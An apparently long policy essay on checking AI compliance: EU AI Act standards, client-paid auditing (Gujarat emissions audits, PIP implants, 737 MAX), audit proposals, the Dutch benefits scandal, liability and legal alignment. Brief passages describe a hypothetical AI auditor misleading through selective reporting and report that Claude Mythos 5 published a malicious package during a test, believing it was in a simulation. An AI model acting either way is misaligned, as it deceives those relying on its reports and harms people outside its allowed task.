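Critics think the EU has misunderstood what standards are for, and that extra time can't fix this. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) that the EU should not use standards to define ethical values or fundamental rights. It also wants laws to be detailed enough to leave the standards bodies little discretion. The AI Act doesn't fit that model well, because it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without defining the term.

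The postponement is evidence for the critics. The standards are legally optional, so the duties could have started in August 2026 without them, but lawmakers thought firms needed the standards first. Anjinho had written in her opening letter that following harmonised standards can be the only practical way for firms to show compliance. A private committee that missed its deadlines therefore helped delay duties set by law, although nobody had given it the power to do so.

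Lawmakers have partly corrected this by setting fixed dates. If the other standards are still missing in December 2027, the duties for hiring tools will apply anyway unless the EU changes the law again. Vendors would then have to interpret the Act without a harmonised standard on bias or accuracy, which would be uncomfortable for them but better for applicants than another postponement.

Both readings seem right about different parts of the system. For logging and cybersecurity, the design was probably sound and the timetable too short, because the aims are fairly clear and engineers know much of what to do. For fairness and other fundamental rights, the design has a flaw that a longer timetable would not fix. The Act leaves difficult choices to people who work in private, with no public record of whose interests they represent. The Commission could have made those choices itself under Article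 41, but it decided not to.

EN 18286 is a poor test of the two readings because it covers how a provider organises its work. The standards on data and accuracy will be a better test. If they give the vendor of the hiring tool a reliable way to measure the gap between men and women, and require it to give the results to people who can judge them, the main problem was haste. If they let the vendor choose its own measure and its own limit, the committee's extra years will not have improved protection for the women the tool rejects.

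## Who checks compliance, and what happens when the checker fails?

Once the missing EU standards exist, someone will have to check that vendors follow them. In many markets, private auditors do this work, and the company being audited chooses and pays its auditor.

This gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Suppose the vendor of the hiring tool asks three firms to quote for a bias audit. A firm known for failing clients will struggle to win the job, while one that passes everyone can charge less because it can do less work. Even a vendor with nothing to hide has little reason to pay extra for a strict audit, since its customers see the same certificate either way.

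An AI auditor who wants to keep a vendor as a client may be able to mislead without lying. For example, the auditor can report that a hiring tool passes suitable men and suitable women at the same rate, and leave out the gap between men's and women's overall pass rates.

Auditors have some incentive to check carefully because their business depends on their reputations. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, collapsed in 2002 after the fraud at its client Enron came to light. But an auditor's reputation suffers only after a failure becomes public, and a biased hiring tool may never cause a scandal.

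### Chimney readings in Gujarat

The best evidence that payment matters comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to send the state pollution board a yearly audit. The plants hired and paid their own auditors, and *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable. This was despite rules that required auditors to have technical qualifications and renew their certification every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and let the board strike off anyone who filed inaccurate reports.

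Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 to carry out, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

The researchers worked with the pollution board on an experiment at 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants for new rules, which ran for two years:

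- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the audit found.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

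If each plant has an independent one-in-five chance of being checked, an auditor who invents results at ten plants has only about an 11% chance (0.8^10) of avoiding every check.

At plants under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of readings for airborne particles were over the legal limit, while the colleges' repeat readings found 59% over it. The auditors' figures also clustered just under the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious.

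| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' repeat readings | 19% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new rules cut that share by 23 percentage points, or roughly 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

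Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut the most. Duflo and colleagues link this to the pollution board's habit of saving its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. In the year before the experiment, the board had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the plants. If the board had been unable to punish anyone, honest reports might have changed very little.

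The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together, though there is some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. The researchers give good reasons to think that the changes depend on each other. A plant could still bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody repeated the readings. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still bring auditors business, even with repeat readings. And an auditor whose fee doesn't cover the laboratory work will skip it.

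The result also comes from only one industry in one state. It is hard to apply to AI mainly because a chimney emits a definite amount of dust, so a second reading can expose a false first one. A second auditor can recalculate the hiring tool's pass rates, but if the standard lets the vendor choose its own measure of fairness, the recalculation will only confirm the vendor's flattering figure. A precise standard makes independent checking much more useful.

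### Thirteen inspections and the wrong silicone

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants, which EU law has put in its highest risk class for medical devices since 2003. To sell them, PIP needed a notified body to assess its quality system and design file. It hired the German testing group TÜV Rheinland, which did the work from 1997 to 2010.

PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. According to *Auslegung der Medizinprodukterichtlinie* (2017), a judgment of the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, TÜV announced its inspections in advance. Before each visit, PIP switched production to the approved gel and showed the inspectors only paperwork for that gel.

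TÜV inspected PIP 13 times between October 1997 and January 2010. French regulators discovered the fraud in March 2010, after PIP's implants had ruptured at an abnormal rate. By then the company had sold nearly a million of them, and Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses* gives an estimate of 400,000 victims, mostly in Latin America. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, received a four-year prison sentence. After the company went out of business, women who wanted compensation turned to TÜV.

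One of them was Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed and sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that if TÜV had checked PIP's delivery notes and invoices, it would have seen that PIP was not using the approved silicone. The German court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law required of a notified body.

In *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not comply, the body had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The Court added that a notified body's work is meant to protect patients, but that national law determines when a body that fails them is liable.

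An auditor doesn't have to read the purchase records until something looks wrong, but in this case the warning signs were in those records.

### One EU rule and two outcomes

Schmitt lost when her case returned to Germany. The Bundesgerichtshof accepted the lower court's finding that TÜV had no reason for suspicion before December 2008, when she received her implants. She pointed to a 2001 warning from American regulators, but it concerned saline implants, and the lower court had found that TÜV learned of it only in 2011. Other evidence came too late for the court to consider. The judges also rejected the argument that the product's danger and the ease of swapping its filling were reason enough for extra checks.

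Three years later the same court was more open to such claims. A health insurer had sued TÜV for about €50,000 for operations on 26 women. The Bundesgerichtshof (2020) held that patients could not rely on the contract between PIP and TÜV, because PIP had signed it to get its product onto the market, not to protect them. But the court also held that patients could in principle sue TÜV for breaking the medical device rules, because those rules exist to protect patients. It sent the case back to Nuremberg for a new decision.

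This opening seems to have helped no claimants. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023), which gives the company's own tally, reports that the last claim pending in Germany had failed, in line with more than 240 earlier German decisions, and that courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain had also rejected claims.

French courts ruled differently, though not consistently. In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon held the notified body and a French company in the same group liable. An appeal court reversed this, and in 2018 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, annulled the reversal and sent the case to Paris, according to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021). In February 2021 the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) became the first appeal court to hold TÜV liable. The court found that over several years PIP had bought far too little gel from its only authorised supplier for the number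 of implants it made. It reasoned that an auditor who compared the two figures would have had to investigate, and that surprise visits would have exposed the fraud.

The Cour de cassation upheld the principle in May 2023. PIP had bought too little approved gel, and none in 2004, and had not hidden this in the accounts available to the auditors. In a companion ruling, the Cour de cassation addressed the Aix court's finding that the auditors should have spotted the gap at their November 2004 visit. The German judgment lists that visit among a series of announced inspections.

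The German and French courts applied the same EU rule and disagreed mainly about the facts. The French courts found a warning sign in papers the auditors already had, while the German courts found none. Schmitt had also argued that the invoices would have exposed PIP, but the German judges took the view that auditors had to read business records only after some other sign of trouble.

The Cour de cassation also said that auditors from TÜV's French company had noted large and recurring departures from the approved quality system, including in sterilisation and the handling of complaints. According to the court, they played these down, recommended that PIP keep its certificate and grew gradually closer to the company they were inspecting. A judgment about one case can't show that PIP's fees caused this behaviour, but critics of client-paid auditing would expect it.

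TÜV can fairly say that it was also a victim, since Mas's conviction covered fraud against it. Its lawyer complained that the courts were pursuing a company that checks procedures because the real culprit no longer existed. Auditors do not have police powers, but that is a reason for modest claims about what a certificate proves, and certifiers rarely advertise those limits.

In the French litigation, the Paris court had limited TÜV's liability to the period from September 2006, but the 2023 ruling struck that limit down. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* stresses that the court annulled the appeal judgments in part or in full and sent the disputes to Lyon, and that some claimants had already lost for good on procedural grounds. Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (2024) reports a later order for TÜV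 to compensate 605 of 1,319 claimants, most of them British. The compensation averages a little over €16,500 per recipient and was ordered nearly 14 years after regulators found the fraud. TÜV's lawyer criticised the ruling and recommended an appeal.

The EU has since changed the rules for medical devices. A 2017 regulation requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years, but manufacturers still choose and pay the notified body.

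### When the regulator delegates to the manufacturer

Even a strong public regulator may not prevent failures like this. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), one of the most experienced safety regulators in the world, approved the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

American law allows the FAA to delegate certification work, and Boeing employees did much of it for the 737 MAX on the agency's behalf. The aircraft's new software, MCAS, could push the nose down on a signal from a single sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful late in development, and later inquiries found that the FAA did not have complete information about it. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey obtained by a congressional committee, 39% of respondents who did delegated certification work said they had felt undue pressure.

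Flying on American airlines was extremely safe throughout the FAA's long history of delegating checks, and the FAA never had enough engineers to check everything itself. The lesson is that a regulator that gets most of its information from the manufacturer can miss what the manufacturer leaves out, however strong its legal powers are, not that regulators should never delegate. In 2020 Congress made the FAA responsible for approving the individual employees who act on its behalf, which took part of the choice of checker away from Boeing.

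### Who checks a high-risk AI system?

PIP at least had to face an outside inspector, but the EU's AI Act doesn't require one for the vendor of a hiring tool. Systems for employment, education, critical infrastructure, essential services (such as credit), policing, migration, courts and elections all go through "internal control". The provider confirms that its quality management system meets the Act, examines its own technical documentation, checks that its design process and monitoring match that documentation, and signs a declaration.

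For some systems, the provider is also the first to assess whether the duties apply. A tool on the Act's list is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The exemption does not cover tools that profile people, so a program that ranks applicants by their personal characteristics would not qualify.

When a biometric system goes to a notified body instead, the provider can choose which one, much as PIP could. But if the police, immigration authorities or EU institutions will use the system, a public authority takes the notified body's place.

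Self-assessment may still work if authorities check the results. EU market surveillance law lets them make unannounced inspections and obtain product samples under a false identity. An authority that re-tested a random share of hiring tools each year would reproduce one of the best features of the Gujarat experiment without private auditors. But the Act sets no minimum share, and an authority with few staff will probably wait for complaints, which may be rare.

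### The audit proposals of 2026

The newest arrangements for checking compliance mostly concern the developers of the most advanced models. The Gujarat case suggests four questions to ask about each arrangement: who picks the auditor, who pays, whether anyone repeats the work, and whether a bad report has consequences.

Making audits compulsory, as state measures such as Illinois's SB 315 do, isn't enough to make them reliable. Audits in Gujarat were already compulsory before the experiment. A statute that requires a developer to get an audit but lets it hire the auditor recreates the system in which 29% of readings were falsely reported as compliant.

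California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, relied on private bodies licensed by the state's attorney general. Developers could choose to be certified by one of these bodies, which would give them a defence in some lawsuits over injuries. Licensing gives the state some control over who certifies. But if developers can choose among several bodies, those bodies have a reason to compete on leniency, and the legal defence makes a lenient certificate more valuable. If a body became too lenient, the attorney general would have to notice and withdraw its licence.

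AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, originally required auditors to enrol with a state agency and gave the public a way to report their misconduct. The reporting channel is useful for anyone who suspects a bad audit. But Gujarat already had similar rules on paper, and the threat of losing certification did not keep auditors there honest until someone began repeating their readings.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and he committed Anthropic to hosting them. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators have a large advantage over TÜV's inspectors, because PIP could prepare for a visit it knew about, while a company would find it much harder to stage an entire year of model training. The disadvantage is that they would share offices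 with the staff they assess, which risks the closeness that the French court described. Because the pledge is voluntary, the company presumably also decides whom to admit and can end the arrangement.

Later that month, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, so it could not stop a company from hiring a lenient auditor or ignoring an auditor's criticism. The main penalty would be public embarrassment, which depends on people finding out what the auditor wrote.

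None of these arrangements clearly has the combination that worked in Gujarat. The embedded evaluators may come closest on access, and SB 813 on public control over who may audit, but both let the developer choose its auditor.

### Would a standards board for audits help?

*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) starts from the problem that nobody has settled what an AI audit should examine. It argues that writing fixed audit standards is actively harmful because the documents multiply, contradict each other and soon go out of date. In less than a year, ChatGPT moved to a new underlying model, then accepted images, then produced them. Before 2023, people also assumed that models that only output text could not carry out long plans. Then programs such as AutoGPT linked several copies of a model to carry out such plans, which audits limited to existing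 uses had not tested for.

One proposal is to create a permanent board that would keep revising audit methods, as accounting boards do for accounting rules. Auditors would examine how a company builds its models as well as the finished models, since some faults, such as tampered training data, can be invisible in the finished model. They would also assess the company's safety culture. Aviation regulators already ask employees how seriously their employer takes safety, and some organisations in human spaceflight gave junior staff more power to stop work when they saw a problem.

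A board like this could supply and update the agreed measure that the second auditor of the hiring tool needs before a repeat test can expose one that makes the tool look better than it is. It could also have required auditors of implant makers to compare purchases with production. But better methods don't change who hires the auditor. Gujarat had a standard format for its audit reports, and auditors filled it with invented numbers. The 737 MAX is also a warning against trusting aviation too much as a model, though Manheim and colleagues say that a new board would have to avoid the failures of the industries it borrows from.

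### Cost, secrecy and too few auditors

Companies object that serious audits are expensive. In Gujarat the new fee was nearly twice the old average, but the old fee was too low to cover the work, so the comparison makes the old system look better than it was. It is harder to decide who would pay into the central fund. The researchers raised the money for their experiment, but a permanent scheme would need taxes or a levy on developers. A flat levy would burden small vendors most. A levy based on revenue would be fairer to them, and a company would pay the same whether it passed or failed its audit.

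Confidentiality is a better objection to outside audits. An auditor who examines a model's training may see trade secrets, and each outsider with access makes a leak of the model more likely. Manheim and colleagues point to finance, where outside auditors see a company's internal books without publishing them. That comparison answers the worry about trade secrets fairly well, but it is less reassuring about security, because a stolen model could do more damage than leaked accounts. Outsiders can also introduce mistakes, as when a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a supplier left its test models connected to the internet. Evaluators can do a lot of testing without holding a copy of the model, but they can't check the training data that way.

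Secrecy can also hide bad audits. The US Food and Drug Administration publishes results from its factory inspections, and AI auditors could similarly publish a summary and give the regulator the full report in confidence. Without at least a public summary, outsiders can't compare auditors' records.

The shortage of auditors may be the most serious obstacle to assigning them at random in AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, and more of them volunteered than the researchers needed. Very few organisations can evaluate the most advanced AI models, and the people with the right skills have often worked for the developers or hope to. If only three groups are competent and one has a contract with the developer, only two are left to choose from.

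This is a reason to begin with the parts that need the fewest people. A public fund can pay even a single evaluator, who then need not fear losing the client. Repeat tests on a random sample need a fraction of the staff that full audits do. A regulator could start assigning auditors at random much sooner for hiring tools and other ordinary products, where many more people know how to calculate a pass rate.

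## Which domestic safeguards are proposed alongside standards?

A good auditor can check whether an organisation follows the rules, but that doesn't help much if the rules themselves ruin people. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, parents suffered partly because of a flawed computer model and a repayment rule that the country's highest administrative court had approved.

From 2005 the Dutch tax authority paid parents an advance towards childcare costs and worked out the final amount later. The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021), by constitutional experts who advise European governments, reports that a parent who couldn't prove she had paid her full share had to repay the whole year's allowance. Suppose childcare cost €12,500 and the state covered 96% of it, the top rate for poorer families, leaving the parent to pay €500. If she could prove she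 had paid only €400, she owed the state €12,000. If the authority had recalculated her allowance from the costs she could prove, she would have owed €96.

From 2013 a risk-scoring model helped choose which parents to investigate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the model learned from past applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect. It scored each new application on several dozen risk factors, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The authority approved low-scoring applications automatically. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring ones, but the system gave them no reasons for the score, and the parents' payments stopped during the review.

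About 69,000 people applied for redress. By February 2026 the government had recognised over 43,000 of them as victims and owed each at least €30,000, according to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026). The true number of victims is disputed. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports on a newspaper investigation that found at least 20,000 parents who were not victims had received compensation.

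### Would a standard have prevented it?

Just Security argues that without a published standard for error rates or human review, there was no "external tripwire" to force a correction. The official inquiries support only part of this argument.

| What went wrong | Could a standard for the model have caught it? |
|---|---|
| Officials reviewed high scores without seeing reasons | Yes |
| Citizenship counted towards the score | Yes, but the law already prohibited this |
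| The model learned from officials' past judgements | Partly, since a test might have relied on the same judgements |
| Parents had to repay everything over a small gap | No |
| Courts upheld those demands until October 2019 | No |
| Managers ignored warnings, and complaints took years | No |

A limit on errors would have helped less than it seems, because someone has to decide what counts as an error. The parent with the missing €100 owed €12,000 under the rule as the authority applied it, so a test would have counted her case as correct. The model could have met a strict accuracy standard and still sent thousands of parents like her into debt.

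Checking a few dozen files would have exposed other mistakes. Between 2012 and 2019, officials decided that 25,000 to 35,000 people had acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from repaying in instalments. According to the Venice Commission, 94% of these decisions were unjustified, because the evidence was unclear or officials had not properly recorded or explained their reasons. Amnesty International reports that officials made this decision by default for suspected fraudsters who owed more than €3,000. That was an office rule, however, so a standard for the model might not have covered it.

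The Dutch tax authority's use of nationality was already unlawful. It should have deleted its data on dual nationality in 2014 but still held it on 1.4 million people in May 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). A parliamentary inquiry summarised in the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) concluded that officials disregarded legal frameworks and did not apply safeguards. They might well have disregarded a technical standard too.

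The repayment rule came from politicians and judges. An earlier inquiry, the Tweede Kamer's *Ongekend onrecht* (2020), found that the Council of State had recommended in 2004 that the law include a hardship clause. The cabinet refused because it wanted the payments to run smoothly and thought exceptions would get in the way. Some lower courts later sided with parents, but the Council of State, which is also the highest administrative court, overruled them until it changed its position on 23 October 2019.

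Existing safeguards also produced several warnings. The government's lawyer had recommended a milder reading of the law. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families, and the tax authority's chief legal adviser, Sandra Palmen, warned of serious problems in an internal memo. Parliament didn't receive her full memo until December 2020.

A published limit might still have made the warnings harder to dismiss. The Tweede Kamer inquiry found that officials treated the ombudsman's case as isolated and already resolved, a view that would have been hard to defend against figures for every family. The missing standard probably helped to hide the harm, but it wasn't the main cause. Amnesty International, which is very critical of the model, calls it a small but important part of the scandal.

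### Powers to inspect and withdraw

A regulator with the power to examine an AI system and stop its use can both check the system honestly and impose consequences for failure. The European Commission is the newest such regulator. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models, although developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

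The Commission can demand a developer's documents and evaluate the model, either directly or through independent experts, with access that can include the source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the EU market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to dangerous models, so it doesn't have to rely entirely on what developers tell it. The Commission can use these powers even though no harmonised standard exists for these models.

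American regulators have some similar powers under older laws. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that falsely flagged customers as shoplifters. The settlement banned the company from using the technology for surveillance for five years.

The Dutch case shows that such powers achieve little when a regulator acts late. The data protection authority published its findings in July 2020, about seven years after the model came into use. It then fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful use of nationality data (IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*), and in 2022 fined it another €3.7 million over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters (DutchNews, 2022). Compensation at the minimum rate for 43,000 victims comes to about €1.3 billion, roughly 200 times the two fines combined. The fines moved money from one part of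 the state to another, and an order in 2014 to stop using citizenship would have helped families more.

Underfunding is part of the problem, and the Dutch House of Representatives inquiry recommended a larger budget for the data protection authority. But a larger budget doesn't guarantee that a regulator will investigate the right issues. A privacy specialist would have found it especially hard to challenge the repayment rule, which did most of the financial damage.

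### Liability and insurance

Liability gives people who are harmed a remedy and firms a reason to prevent the harm. The EU's new product liability directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the producer was careless. If the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the injured person shows that it is likely. A producer can't escape liability merely by showing that it followed a voluntary standard.

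The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination on its own. A woman rejected by a biased hiring tool therefore cannot claim compensation under it unless the rejection causes a harm it covers, such as a medically recognised psychological injury. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, but withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

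Ordinary damages also give firms too little incentive to prevent a catastrophe, because a bankrupt company can't pay for one. In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed using punitive damages in smaller cases to strengthen that incentive. Suppose a developer's practice has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, far more than the developer could pay. The expected harm is $1 million. Suppose the same practice also has a 1% chance of causing a $5 million accident. If a court would add $100 million in punitive damages after such an accident, the developer would face an extra expected cost of $1 million (1% of $100 million), equal to the expected harm from the catastrophe.

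The proposal would require a court to estimate a one-in-a-million risk after seeing only the smaller accident. If the true risk were one in 100,000, the right award would be $1 billion. The proposal also works only if smaller accidents tend to come before larger ones and arise from the same practice.

Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, so that an insurer with money at stake assesses the risk beforehand. But in late 2025 several insurers asked American state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. A government that made insurance compulsory might have to help provide it, as the United States did for nuclear power by capping operators' liability.

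### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Regulators and courts can't act on failures they never hear about. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The same law protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks. New York's version, which takes effect in January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours.

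The EU defines incidents more broadly than California, whose law mainly covers disasters and dangerous loss of control. Once the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, providers will have to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as discrimination against women by a hiring tool.

AI regulators could fairly cheaply copy the way aviation encourages people to report mistakes. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA instead of to the regulator that licenses them. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. Separating the people who learn from mistakes from those who punish them makes it less risky to be honest.

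Incident reporting won't help if nobody recognises the incident. A pilot knows when two aircraft have nearly collided, but a vendor sees only a list of ranked applicants, and no single rejection looks like a failure. The vendor has to compare the results for men and women before it has anything to report, so reporting works much better alongside a standard that requires that comparison.

Whistleblowers can fill some of the gap, but they need someone outside their organisation who will listen. Palmen's memo stayed inside the tax authority, and the Venice Commission found that warnings from ordinary case managers either didn't reach senior managers or made no difference. EU whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

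### Explanation and appeal

A right to an explanation would have helped many of the Dutch parents. A family could lose its whole allowance over a missing signature, and when parents asked what was wrong with their application, the tax authority often didn't answer. If it had, some could have supplied what was missing.

EU data protection law already restricts decisions made entirely by computer. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a hiring tool's ranking might count if recruiters nearly always follow it, so an employer couldn't avoid the rules by having someone click "reject". In 2025 the Court added that people can ask for an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. If the company claims this would reveal a trade secret, a regulator or court can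 review the information and decide what the company must disclose.

Explanations and appeals are much better at correcting individual mistakes than at changing a bad rule. The Dutch parents could appeal, and some won at first, but their appeals were useless while the highest court accepted the rule. Many also had little money or experience of official procedures. The Dutch House of Representatives inquiry recommended easier access to legal aid and a right to personal contact with officials. The Venice Commission suggested a simple, informal way to complain and hardship clauses in future laws.

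Allowing organisations to sue can overcome some of these difficulties. In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a different Dutch system for predicting welfare fraud, because the legislation behind it did not protect privacy well enough. Campaign groups and a trade union brought the case, so no family had to discover that the system had singled it out or pay for a lawyer. In a similar case over a hiring tool, the court could examine the pattern across all applicants if it made the employer disclose its data.

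### Private regulators with public targets

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets" as a way to bring more expertise into regulation. The government would set a target, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators to achieve it. Each AI company would have to hire one. These regulators would write their own detailed rules, test systems and penalise clients that broke the rules, while competing to meet the target at the lowest cost. The government would check their results and revoke the licences of those that failed.

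These firms would have more power than ordinary auditors, because they could write new rules as well as check compliance with existing ones. That would help most where technology changes faster than committees can write standards. No country appears to regulate AI this way in 2026, although California's SB 813 used part of the idea by providing for licensed certifiers. England and Wales have a partial precedent in legal services, where a public board oversees separate regulators for different kinds of lawyers, but those regulators don't compete for clients in the way Hadfield and Clark envisage.

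Competition could easily make the private regulators lenient. Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han studied this with a mathematical model in which companies and regulators copy the most successful strategies. They found that paying private regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour works badly, because companies adjust their behaviour to how closely they are monitored, which leaves the regulators little reason to develop better methods. They recommend paying regulators regularly, but withholding payment if the government finds that a regulator missed something it should have caught. The result depends on simplified assumptions, but it fits the Gujarat experiment, where auditors became more accurate once others repeated their readings.

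A public target can also be the wrong one. The Dutch tax authority had a clear target. Its new fraud checks had to recover enough money to pay for themselves. The 2024 inquiry concluded that this encouraged officials to look for fraud even where there was none. A private regulator with that target would have had the same incentive, and might have pursued the target more effectively.

### AI that follows the law

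The safeguards so far act on companies and public bodies. Another approach is to build respect for the law into the AI system. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, describe three ways to do this:

- Developers could make a system obey the legal rules that would apply to a person doing the same job. A system that markets a product, for example, would refuse to commit fraud.
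- They could teach it methods that judges use to interpret laws and apply them to new situations.
- They could use legal concepts as models for the relationship between an AI system and the people it works for, much as the law already sets out what a human agent owes a client.

Using law to guide how AI systems behave would help with the choice of values, which standards committees handle badly. Kolt and colleagues argue that democratic law has more public legitimacy than values written by a company. They also want researchers to test whether systems comply with the law in realistic settings. For instance, a tester could tell an AI recruiting assistant to screen out pregnant women and record how often it refused.

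Whoever designs such a test has to choose which areas of law the system must follow, how it should interpret them, and how reliably it must comply. They also have to choose which country's law applies. A hiring assistant might be developed in California, run on servers in Ireland and reject an applicant in Nairobi. Kolt and colleagues suggest that the choice could depend on the location of the server, the developer, the user or the affected person, but don't settle on one. New York and California have taken a small step by defining some risks from advanced AI in terms of acts that would be crimes if a human committed them, but wider institutional support is lacking.

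In the Dutch case, a system that followed the law would have refused to use citizenship to score applicants. Until October 2019, however, it would probably have demanded the full €12,000 from the parent with the missing €100, because the highest administrative court said she owed it. A system trained in legal interpretation might have adopted the milder reading that the government's own lawyer had recommended, but a computer would then have been overruling a court, which few people would want as a general practice. The system could reasonably have flagged the case to a human and explained the doubt.

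Following the law also requires getting the facts right. When Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package during a test, it had convinced itself that it was in a simulation. Instructions to respect computer crime law might not have stopped it, because it didn't think it was attacking anyone. Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a "lower bound" and say it isn't a substitute for regulating companies.

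### Obedient models and bad instructions

Joe Edelman and colleagues proposed full-stack alignment in 2025 because an AI system can do exactly what its owner wants and still harm people. Wa Nkongolo (2026), in *Pluralism in AI Governance*, summarises it as alignment of the AI system, the organisation that uses it and the wider institutions around them. A regulator would therefore assess the organisation's aims and incentives as well as the model.

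For example, the tax authority's model flagged applications that resembled ones officials had already rejected, and sent them to officials who needed to recover money. A more accurate model would have found more parents with incomplete paperwork. Dobbe's work on system safety makes a related point about accidents, but full-stack alignment also addresses organisations that work as intended and pursue the wrong goal.

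Its supporters want to replace what they call "thin" measures of value, such as clicks and purchases, with "thick" ones that reflect people's reasons and circumstances. Money recovered from suspected fraudsters was a thin measure. A thicker one might have tracked whether families entitled to help were getting it.

It's not clear how a regulator would enforce this. An inspector can test whether a model uses citizenship, but there is no agreed test for whether a tax authority or a company has good values, and officials who could punish organisations for bad ones would have wide discretion. For now, the idea seems more useful as a set of questions to ask before an organisation starts using AI, such as whether anyone's budget depends on how many people the system flags, and whether the staff who review its decisions can overrule it without damaging their careers. Answering either question would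 have revealed more about the Dutch fraud checks than another accuracy test.

### When the institutions are the problem

The Dutch scandal weakens the case for relying on institutions to make up for the limits of standards. The Netherlands had a privacy regulator, an ombudsman, courts and a free press, yet the 2024 inquiry concluded that the legislature, the executive and the judiciary had all failed. It also found that journalists had helped drive the harsh policy on fraud, and warned that the underlying patterns remained and that more scandals could follow.

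DutchNews' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) reports that the Dutch privacy regulator, looking back on 2023, wrote that "very little has changed" in the government's use of algorithms. A state commission has since developed a discrimination test for public bodies, but IamExpat's *Over 4.000 childcare benefit scandal victims still await Dutch aid* reports that the test will remain voluntary.

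The Venice Commission was more positive, concluding that the institutions did eventually work, though far too late. Pressure came from parents' lawyers, the ombudsman, journalists and individual members of parliament, among others. This suggests that safeguards are most likely to survive an institution's failure when many different people can use them. Whistleblower protection and lawsuits by organisations fit this description, as long as the courts eventually listen. Relying on a single regulator is riskier, however strong its powers, because everything depends on whether it acts.

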